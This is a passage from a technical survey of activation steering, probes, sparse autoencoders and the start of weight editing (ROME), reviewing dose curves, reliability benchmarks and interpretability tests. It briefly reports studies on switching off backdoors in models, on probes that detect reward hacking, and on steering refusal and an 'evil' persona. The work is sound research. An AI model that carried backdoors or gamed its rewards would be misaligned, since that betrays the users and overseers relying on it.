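|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 21% | 7% | 29% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 69% | 92% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | nearly 100% |

As steering gets stronger, the combined probability of all joyful words rises and then levels off, while the probability of "happy" rises and then falls below its level without steering. An experimenter who measured only "happy" would conclude that strong steering makes the model less joyful.

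Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical in a simplified model. Their model turns each context directly into a vector and the vector into logits, treats a concept as a set of tokens, and fits its training data perfectly. As the dose rises, the probabilities of most tokens peak and then decline, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The peaks come at different doses for different prompts, so no single dose is best for all of them.

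They also derive what steering does to the model's general performance. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the contexts in $P$, minus its average after those in $N$. For small doses, the model's loss increases by approximately

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2 \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the next tokens in that context. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the damage. That steering can only do harm follows from the assumption of a perfect fit, because any change to a model that already fits its data perfectly makes the fit worse. But in tests of eleven real language models on a million tokens of web text, the loss also rose on both sides of zero.

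At very high doses, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. A transformer rescales its final vector before computing the logits, so a large enough $\alpha v$ determines nearly all of the result. Suppose two prompts give the opposite vectors (0, 2) and (0, −2). Adding 20 times (1, 0) and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), which are almost the same. With a dose of 200 for "math", the most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

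In practice, dose curves are less regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three shapes for five traits in one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the model's behaviour suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium doses made the model worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, higher doses only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no other action replaced it. The length of the vector did not predict the shape of the curve.

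Curved responses also make settings harder to compare. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares steering in chat with steering in agents, rejects the assumption that the effect is proportional to the dose. In the table above, raising the dose from 1 to 2 adds 35 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 7. The same vector can therefore look strong or weak depending on where each setting starts on the curve.

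### One direction with four effects

Many researchers explain steering by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two parts of this hypothesis that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first is that a larger component along a direction means the concept is more strongly present, or that there is more confidence that it is present. The second is that the model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors.

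Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The objective rewarded the desired responses and penalized changes to the model's output distribution. In the first experiment, a single vector steered common language models toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Each task had its own dose, at which the vector steered toward that task alone. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

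Both results are easy to reproduce in a network with nonlinear layers. Let $a$ be the amount of some direction in an activation, and suppose a later layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3).$$

This equals 1 at $a = 2$, and 0 whenever $a$ is below 1 or above 3. A similar combination with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 is nonzero only between 4 and 6. Adding one direction in amounts of 2 and 5 can then trigger unrelated behaviours. For the second experiment, let $b$ be the amount of another direction. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 when both are 1. It is not known whether Hewitt's models work this way, but their design allows it.

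An experimenter who had tried $v_1$ only at dose $\alpha_2$ would reasonably have called it the direction for the second task. An experimenter could make the same mistake with a vector that makes a model honest. Success at one dose is evidence about only one point on a line through activation space, so it doesn't establish that the model represents honesty as a direction, which is a claim about the whole line.

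Hewitt went looking for strange vectors, but sees no reason to believe the obvious objection that vectors from averaged activations are more natural. Hewitt argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

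A difference of means has at least one modest advantage over a trained vector. Adding it at dose 1 moves the average activation of the set $N$ exactly onto the average of the set $P$, so ordinary inputs do differ along this vector by about this amount, which isn't guaranteed for a trained vector. The advantage is modest because an average may itself be a state that no input produces, like the middle of the weekday loop. Hewitt's experiments show that directions with several unrelated effects exist in ordinary models, but we don't yet know how often standard steering vectors are among them.

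The inference also fails in reverse, because several vectors can have the same effect. In 2024 the LessWrong writer jacob g w reported finding multiple steering vectors in one language model that were all perpendicular to one another but produced very similar behaviour, so they cannot each be the only direction for that behaviour.

A single name, such as "risk-taking", can also cover behaviours that respond to different steering vectors. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models both when the models answered questionnaires about risk and when they performed risky tasks. Across nine ways of making the vectors, the directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. Similarly, a vector that makes a model describe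 itself as honest may have little effect on whether it tells the truth.

### What evidence for linear structure remains

Hewitt accepts that language models have a surprising amount of linear structure. Adding vectors steers them, and linear probes recover many properties, even the loop of weekdays. The experiments rule out the strong claim that every direction behaves linearly, but some directions may still do so, at least in some contexts.

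*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed a difference vector for each pair of contrasting examples and found that steering works better when these vectors point in similar directions. Steering also works better when the activations of the positive and negative examples are further apart. Both results fit the idea that some behaviours have a coherent direction and others do not. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that the separation measures it tried did not predict steering success.

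If concepts were directions and later layers treated them linearly, the angle between two steering vectors should predict how steering one behaviour affects the other. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this with CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. The angles predicted the effects better than chance, but only modestly.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a more negative result for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include that concept's. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The fault could be in the autoencoder rather than the vector, and the next section covers evidence on features that bears on this.

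### Steered states that no prompt produces

Adding a vector can also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that this almost always happens. "Non-surjective" means that prompts do not cover all the possible activations. A prompt is a finite string of tokens, so there are only countably many prompts, and each gives one activation at a given layer and position. The activation space is continuous, so the activations that prompts produce are only scattered points in it. A steered activation matches one of them only if the added vector moves it exactly onto another of these points.

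The theorem assumes that the MLPs use very smooth functions such as GELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps, and that the network computes with exact numbers. For weights $\Theta$, let $\tilde r(\Theta)$ be the steered activation on one prompt and $r'(\Theta)$ the natural activation on another. Define

$$g(\Theta) = \|r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta)\|^2,$$

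which is zero exactly when the two activations match. Because $g$ is so smooth, there are only two possibilities: it is zero for all weights, or it is zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $(\theta - 2)^2$ is zero only at $\theta = 2$, and a random draw from a continuous range has no chance of hitting exactly 2. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly drawn weights therefore give a match with probability zero, and training preserves this property.

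The proof covers random vectors and differences between means, where each mean is taken over at least two prompts. An experimenter could still choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

This result is limited because it concerns only exact matches between steered and natural states. It would still hold if the steering vector were shrunk to a billionth of its length, even though the model would then behave as it does without steering. We therefore can't tell from the theorem how far a steered state is from the nearest natural one, or whether the difference matters to later layers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

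Their experiments address distance more directly, on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector related to refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. An algorithm called SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then does the same at each later position. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations in every model, but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered.

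That failure was almost guaranteed. The first position has no earlier text, so a natural activation there can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers got a more informative result when they chose the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually gave back the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered response when run. The steered activations were therefore not close to those of another prompt of the same length that would explain the new behaviour.

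Longer prompts might still produce states similar to the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues tested this by putting up to 64 examples of steered responses before the test prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model often gave the kind of answer that steering produces, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. A long prefix changes activations whatever it contains, so the growing distance is weak evidence by itself. The experiment does show that the model can produce a similar response from quite different internal states. A steered model may therefore be doing something it never does on ordinary text, such as using a hidden pathway.

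### How reliable steering is as control

Someone who only wanted to change a model's behaviour could ignore all of this if steering worked reliably. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on three models. In one test, the model had to follow a format rule it was not shown, such as using only lower-case letters. The researchers made the steering vectors by running 1,014 questions with and without the instruction, then applied them to new questions. Other tests covered tool use, mathematics and judging whether an agent's next action was safe. The table gives the success rates (%) for two of the models.

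| Test | Qwen3-8B: unmodified | Prompted | Best steering | Llama-3.1-8B: unmodified | Prompted | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a format rule | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| Choose the right tool action, then complete the follow-up | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Use tools over several turns | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Solve mathematics problems (MATH500) | 81.4 | 79.3 | 84.3 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
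| Judge whether actions are safe | 37.2 | 46.9 | 48.3 | 34.7 | 51.1 | 46.1 |

The steering columns show the best of five methods on each test, which overstates how well steering works because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best. Even so, prompting was far better at making models follow format rules. No steering method got any of the three models to end its answer with "Hope this helps!", perhaps because a constant intervention is poorly suited to a rule that applies only at the end.

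Where steering beat prompting, the margins were small. In multi-turn tool use, steering led by six conversations out of 600 on Qwen3-8B and by one on the third model, Gemma-2-9B-it. In mathematics, the best method solved between 2 and 9 more problems out of 280 than the unmodified model. In the safety test, no method scored much above 51% on any model, and always giving the more common of the two labels would score at least 50%.

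Steering also had side effects. Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama's reasoning without making its answers worse. CAA cut the length by 19.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. A prompt shortened the reasoning more, by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

Earlier work had reached similar conclusions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and that in several datasets it was the opposite of the intended one for almost half of the inputs. An average improvement can hide this. If a vector raises the scores of 55 prompts by 4 points each and lowers those of 45 by 2 points each, the average gain is 1.3 points. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) warned that steering often degrades a model's general performance, and that many papers either did not measure this or used methods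 that understated it. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores steered text for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, found that prompting outperformed the steering methods it tested.

Raj limited how much steering could lower scores on three standard benchmarks, using limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For each behaviour, he chose a layer and then the steering strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss stayed within the limit. He then froze these choices and tested them on new data. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new data. But only 37.5% of the interventions chosen under the 1-point limit both still worked and stayed within it. The share rose to 72.7% with the 3-point limit and 76.8% with the 5-point limit.

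Some failures under the strictest budget probably reflect sampling noise, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering changed 10% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower end would be more than one percentage point below zero even though average accuracy had not changed. Interventions that passed could still harm abilities the benchmarks do not measure, and their effects carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text.

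Loss of fluency is a particular problem when steering free text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested honesty and compassion vectors on Qwen3.6-27B. Uniform steering at higher strengths made the text less predictable and less coherent. Two methods that controlled the shift in activations more closely avoided much of this loss.

### Tests that would support a stronger claim

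Successful steering is evidence that a vector, at the layer and strength tested, changes the measured behaviour on prompts like those in the test. The name given to that behaviour may still overstate what the vector changes. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action was taboo, normal or expected, with "taboo" always labelled A, "normal" B and "expected" C. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters to test whether a vector meant to favour "expected" would favour whichever letter now stood for "expected" or still favour C.

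| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The numbers are changes in log-likelihood margins, averaged over four models and three pairs of meanings. With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result. With every other assignment, the vectors shifted the margin towards the old letters more than towards the intended meanings, and in two cases they shifted it slightly away from those meanings.

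The problem was smaller on another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad. The vectors mostly followed the meaning there, though Gao and colleagues also steered at earlier layers. Raj scored answers by their meaning rather than by a fixed letter, which guards against the problem. In general, though, a claim about a concept needs tests that change the format, wording and kind of task while keeping the concept the same, not just new questions in the old format.

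Researchers also need to know how much of an effect comes from pushing the model in any direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo to write more or fewer social story events. At a dose of 16, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering upwards raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering downwards lowered it by 17.8, so the chosen direction had an effect of its own. Compared with the unsteered model, steering downwards lowered the measure by about 24 points, but the random direction alone accounted for more than a quarter of that drop. A single random direction is also a weak baseline, since another might have had a different effect.

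*SteerCheck* (2026) uses three sets of comparison vectors. One consists of random directions in the whole activation space, and another of random directions within the eight main directions of natural variation. For the third, the researchers take the difference vectors $d_i$ that make up the steering vector, flip the sign of each at random, and average:

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

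Shuffling keeps the data and the method of construction but is meant to destroy the link to the behaviour. With only four pairs, it fails one time in eight, because all four get the same sign and the shuffle reproduces the original vector or its exact opposite. Raj's vectors substantially outperformed shuffled vectors, random vectors of the same length, and vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. This is good evidence that Raj's vectors carry something specific to the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it.

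Hewitt's results make it necessary to report the whole dose curve, including negative doses, and to check at each dose for behaviours other than the intended one. A claim that more of the direction means more of the concept predicts a steady change over some range, and the range should be part of the claim. To make doses comparable between layers and models, Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length $r$ of the activations at that layer:

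$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{r}$$

If the vector has length 2, activations have an average length of 40 and the dose is 5, then $\eta = 0.25$. This ratio measures the size of the push relative to the average activation length, but a push of the same size may be ordinary along one direction and extreme along another.

To find out which it is, researchers can record how far activations extend along $v$ on ordinary prompts. Suppose the values are normally between 3 and 6 for honest answers and between 0 and 2 for dishonest ones. Steering that raises a value from 1 to 5 could plausibly imitate what the model does by itself, but steering that raises it to 30 could not. Even within the normal range, steering may not imitate what the model does, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

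The most direct evidence that the model uses $v$ comes from tests that don't add the vector. If the model represents honesty along $v$, the values that occur naturally along $v$ should predict honest answers on new kinds of prompt, and swapping those values between ordinary runs should change the answers to match. Removing the variation along $v$ should also make it harder to tell honest and dishonest answers apart by their causes. A vector that fails all of these tests can still be useful for controlling the model.

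## Whether features that are easy to read are good for steering

Many researchers use probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions whose values indicate something about the model, such as whether it is answering honestly, and then steer with those directions. But both tools are trained only on the model's activations, whereas the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the change.

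### How probes and autoencoders read a property

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match a set of labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". The vector $w$ is the probe's reading direction.

An SAE needs no labels. It computes a list of feature values $f$ from the activation and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

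$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = W_D f + b_D$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

Each SAE feature has a reading direction, which is a row of the encoder matrix $W_E$, and a writing direction, which is a column of the decoder matrix $W_D$. People who steer with SAEs normally add the writing direction, which is better than adding a probe's reading direction. But the writing direction is trained to reconstruct activations, and a direction can be useful for that even if it has no effect on later layers.

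### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a concept $c$ is either 1 or −1, and an activation has two coordinates:

$$h_1 = c + \varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = \varepsilon_2$$

The two noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Someone who guesses $c$ from the sign of $h_1$ will be right 84% of the time. The second coordinate says nothing about $c$ by itself, but it is a good estimate of the noise in the first, so a probe can subtract it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two values of $c$, the best reading direction is

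$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \propto (1, -0.9).$$

This probe is right 99% of the time. Now let the next layer compute $y = h_1 + h_2$, and push the activation by a distance of 1 in three directions:

| Direction of the push | Change in the probe's score $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ | Change in the output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reading direction, (0.74, −0.67) | 1.35 | 0.07 |
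| Most effective direction for $y$, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.07 | 1.41 |

Steering along the reading direction hardly changes the output because it raises one coordinate and lowers the other by almost as much. It also quickly moves the activation away from natural states, because natural activations within each class have a standard deviation of only 0.32 along that direction, compared with 1.38 along (0.71, 0.71).

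The push that changes $y$ most does so by shifting the activation as noise would, leaving the concept almost unchanged. It would therefore be a good way to control $y$ but poor evidence about how $c$ affects $y$. Only a push along the difference of means turns an average activation for $c = -1$ into an average one for $c = 1$, which it does at a distance of 2.

None of this can be worked out from the activations alone. If the next layer computed $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ instead, the activations and the probe would be the same, but the probe's direction would now be the best one for steering.

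### The case for judging interpretability by intervention

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that intervention should be a fundamental goal of interpretability. Researchers often justify interpretability methods by the hope of controlling models, but few systematically test whether the methods allow it. Interventions can also test explanations. If a feature represents references to Paris, increasing it should make the model mention Paris more often.

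Comparing methods this way is awkward because they describe activations in different terms. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat each method as an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into readable features $z$, and a decoder, which turns edited features back into an activation:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad z' = \mathrm{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat x' = z'D^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is the method's dictionary of features, and $\sigma$ is often the identity, which changes nothing. They compared four methods:

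| Method | What a feature is | How an edit returns to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The score for one vocabulary token, as if the current layer were the last | Through an approximate inverse of the model's output matrix |
| Tuned lens | The same kind of score, after a learned linear correction | Through an approximate inverse of the corrected matrix |
| SAE | A learned feature that someone labels afterwards | Through the SAE's decoder |
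| Linear probe | A property for which there are labelled examples | By adding the probe's weights to the activation |

For the lenses and the SAEs, they set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature value in $z$. They used steering vectors and ordinary prompting as baselines.

The main test used ten easily detected topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The intervention success rate measured how often the topic appeared in the model's text. A Llama model rated the text's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text. To compare edits fairly, Bhalla and colleagues measured each edit's size relative to the original activation, $\|\hat x' - x\| / \|x\|$.

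Every probe classified its training and test sentences with 100% accuracy. But the probes, SAEs and steering vectors all needed much larger edits than the two lenses to bring up the topic reliably. The lenses succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time with coherence close to normal. On the three models that could follow instructions, prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. Prompting was also generally better for more complex targets, particularly for making a model answer in French.

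Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weakness to spurious correlations in the training sentences. A probe that subtracts noise, as in the two-dimensional example, would also steer badly, but that is unlikely to be the main problem here, because the probes pointed in similar directions to the steering vectors, which are plain differences of averages and also steered poorly. For the SAEs, they mostly blame inaccurate labels. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

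The comparison also favours the lenses, because a lens feature is the score for a word and the test checks whether that word appears. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens at all for French, because steering towards a language does not mean inserting a particular word.

### How a control test can mislead

Bhalla and colleagues use the success rate of interventions to measure whether an explanation is correct, but a wrong explanation can also pass this test. For example, Hewitt's vector that steers towards four tasks would pass as the direction for any one of them. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits even when both made the model mention the right topic, so success cannot identify the direction the model normally uses.

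Steering with a feature can also fail when the description of the feature is correct. Suppose a feature accurately registers that the prompt mentioned coffee, and the model uses it to work out what "it" refers to in the next sentence. Increasing the feature need not make the model write about coffee. Similarly, in the AND circuit from the section on activation patching, A is one of the two inputs that determine the answer, but switching it on does nothing while B is off. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAEs and probes are biased towards information about earlier tokens, while the lenses are designed to show what comes next. If so, an SAE feature may fail their test because it describes the input, which doesn't make the description wrong.

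A fairer test would compare an intervention's actual effect with the effect the description predicts, even if the description predicts no effect. Someone who correctly describes the two-dimensional network would predict that a push along the probe's direction barely changes $y$, so the failure to steer would support the description.

Labels based on what activates a feature are often too coarse to predict the effect of steering with it. In a 2026 example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model has to name the colour of a sapphire. Three features all look as if they could be related to blue, but only one has a steering effect on that prompt when the experimenter multiplies its value by a negative number. Anthropic's researchers deliberately collected ten such groups, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

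### Ninety autoencoders compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for a general relationship between how interpretable an SAE is and how useful it is for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each one on both.

For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. For steering, they added features' writing directions while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge rated the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and they combined the ratings as

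$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac1C + \frac1I + \frac1F}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so a low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Six steering strengths were tried on five instructions, and the best one was tested on five other instructions.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two scores agree. It is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token ($\tau = 0.54$). Among those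 with over 500, it was slightly negative, though these groups are too small to rule out zero.

These are comparisons between whole SAEs. They do not show whether the more readable features within one SAE are better for steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's output. They increased one feature at a time and measured the change in

$$C_k = -\frac1k \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j,$$

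where the sum covers the $k$ most likely next tokens. Features with a large change in either direction became candidates, and for each SAE they kept the group of candidates that steered best. The average steering scores rose considerably:

| Model | No selection | Selection by an earlier output-based score | Selection by change in $C_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
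| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Keeping the best group somewhat inflates the scores in the last column, and even 0.399 is low on a scale that goes up to 2. Still, both ways of selecting features by their effect on the output helped on every model.

The paper finds that an SAE's interpretability does not predict its percentage gain in steering score from this selection ($\tau = -0.069$, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067). It claims on this basis that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, but showing that would require correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection, not with the gains. If selection doubled every SAE's steering score, the gains would all be equal and could not correlate with anything, but the more interpretable SAEs would still steer better as often as before.

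### A property that steering did not change

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tried to steer with a direction that was easy to read. They used the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a realized loss, when they have sold the shares.

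Researchers took 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about an open outcome and one about a settled outcome, and computed the difference between Gemma 3 4B's average layer-18 activations on the two kinds of prompt. On 756 new pairs, the settled prompt had the higher value along the direction of this difference 91% of the time. On the 324 pairs that also included a request to make a bet or an investment choice, it had the higher value 81% of the time.

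They then added the direction at several positive and negative strengths and asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs for both positive and negative strengths, whereas a direction that controlled risk-taking should have raised it for one sign and lowered it for the other.

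This could mean that Gemma's bets don't depend on the property, or that the intervention was too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that weakness is unlikely because reversing the push should at least have reversed the effect, but a push too weak to do anything will also do nothing in reverse. Their own check suggests the intervention was weak. When they asked the model directly whether an outcome was realized, steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. They also steered at only one layer and only at the final token, and acknowledge that other settings might work.

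The runs without steering provide better evidence. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were almost uncorrelated with differences in the wager (0.07) or the risk level (0.001). Gemma's bets seem not to depend much on what this direction measures. If so, someone with an accurate description of how Gemma chooses its bets could have predicted that steering along this direction would fail.

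Steering can change risk-taking. In the study described in the last section, Kocielnik and colleagues used two gambling tasks and counted a direction as effective if its average effect exceeded the average for random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or from personality profiles changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the gambling in none of 40 combinations. Directions derived from the models' earlier choices in the task changed the gambling in all 16 combinations. One of the two methods used to derive directions from those choices was a logistic probe.

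A probe can therefore give a good steering direction if it reads the decision the model is about to make, but the control may be narrow. On the other gambling task, these directions kept only 7% of their effect, so they are unlikely to represent a general preference for risk.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They built one direction from six questions Anthropic had used for probes that detect such backdoors, and it did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger.

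### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Probes and SAEs have to be trained separately, but each of the model's own MLP neurons already has a reading direction and a writing direction. In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, each neuron reads along a row of $W_1$ and adds its activation times the corresponding column of $W_2$ to the residual stream.

Most researchers gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written under Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons look less confusing when one also considers what they contribute to the model's computation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron contributes "John" in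 both cases, but an automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention this connection. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without labelled examples, based on both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

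This is expected if reading and steering depend on different properties. A trained classifier can combine evidence from many coordinates and cancel noise, whereas a neuron does so only to the extent that this helped the model during training. But the model already uses the neuron's writing direction to affect later layers. Prompting often beats trained steering methods, so matching them is a modest achievement. Steering with a neuron also adds its vector in contexts where the neuron would normally be inactive, so successful steering does not show that the neuron ordinarily produces the behaviour.

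### Choosing a tool by its purpose

A trained probe is usually the best choice for detection if there are good labels, and neurons are worth trying if there are no labels. When a probe is used for detection, its accuracy on new kinds of text matters more than whether its direction can steer the model. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect models that cheat to earn rewards, and detecting the cheating doesn't require the probes to stop it.

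The results suggest that steering works better with directions chosen for their effect on the output, or built from the model's decisions in the task at hand, than with directions chosen because they are easy to read. A readable label can help find candidate directions, but it is weak evidence that they will steer well, and any candidate still needs to be compared with prompting.

A description needs both kinds of evidence, from reading the activations and from testing its predictions by intervention.

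Tools for reading and steering the same model are also unreliable tests of each other. In the two-dimensional example, a push along the probe's own direction would greatly change the probe's reading but hardly change the behaviour, while the push that most changes the behaviour would hardly affect the reading. Questionnaires have the same weakness as a check on behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changes gambling with the reverse of one that changes self-description, the models' reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

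## Weight editing: changing a fact without finding where it is stored

Weight editing changes some of a model's parameters once and the effect lasts, whereas a steering vector affects the model only while it is being added. The best-known method grew out of interpretability research. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, then edited the weights there, and the edits worked. Later experiments showed that an edit's success is almost unrelated to where tracing locates the fact, so the successful edits were weaker evidence than they first seemed that the researchers had found the right place.

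### How ROME rewrites one association

Meng and colleagues call their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, the key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ at the last token of the subject, and the value is $W_2 k$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose an editor wants the model to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Rome". ROME needs three things:

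1. The key $k^*$ for the Space Needle, which is the average of the neuron activations at the end of that name over several texts.
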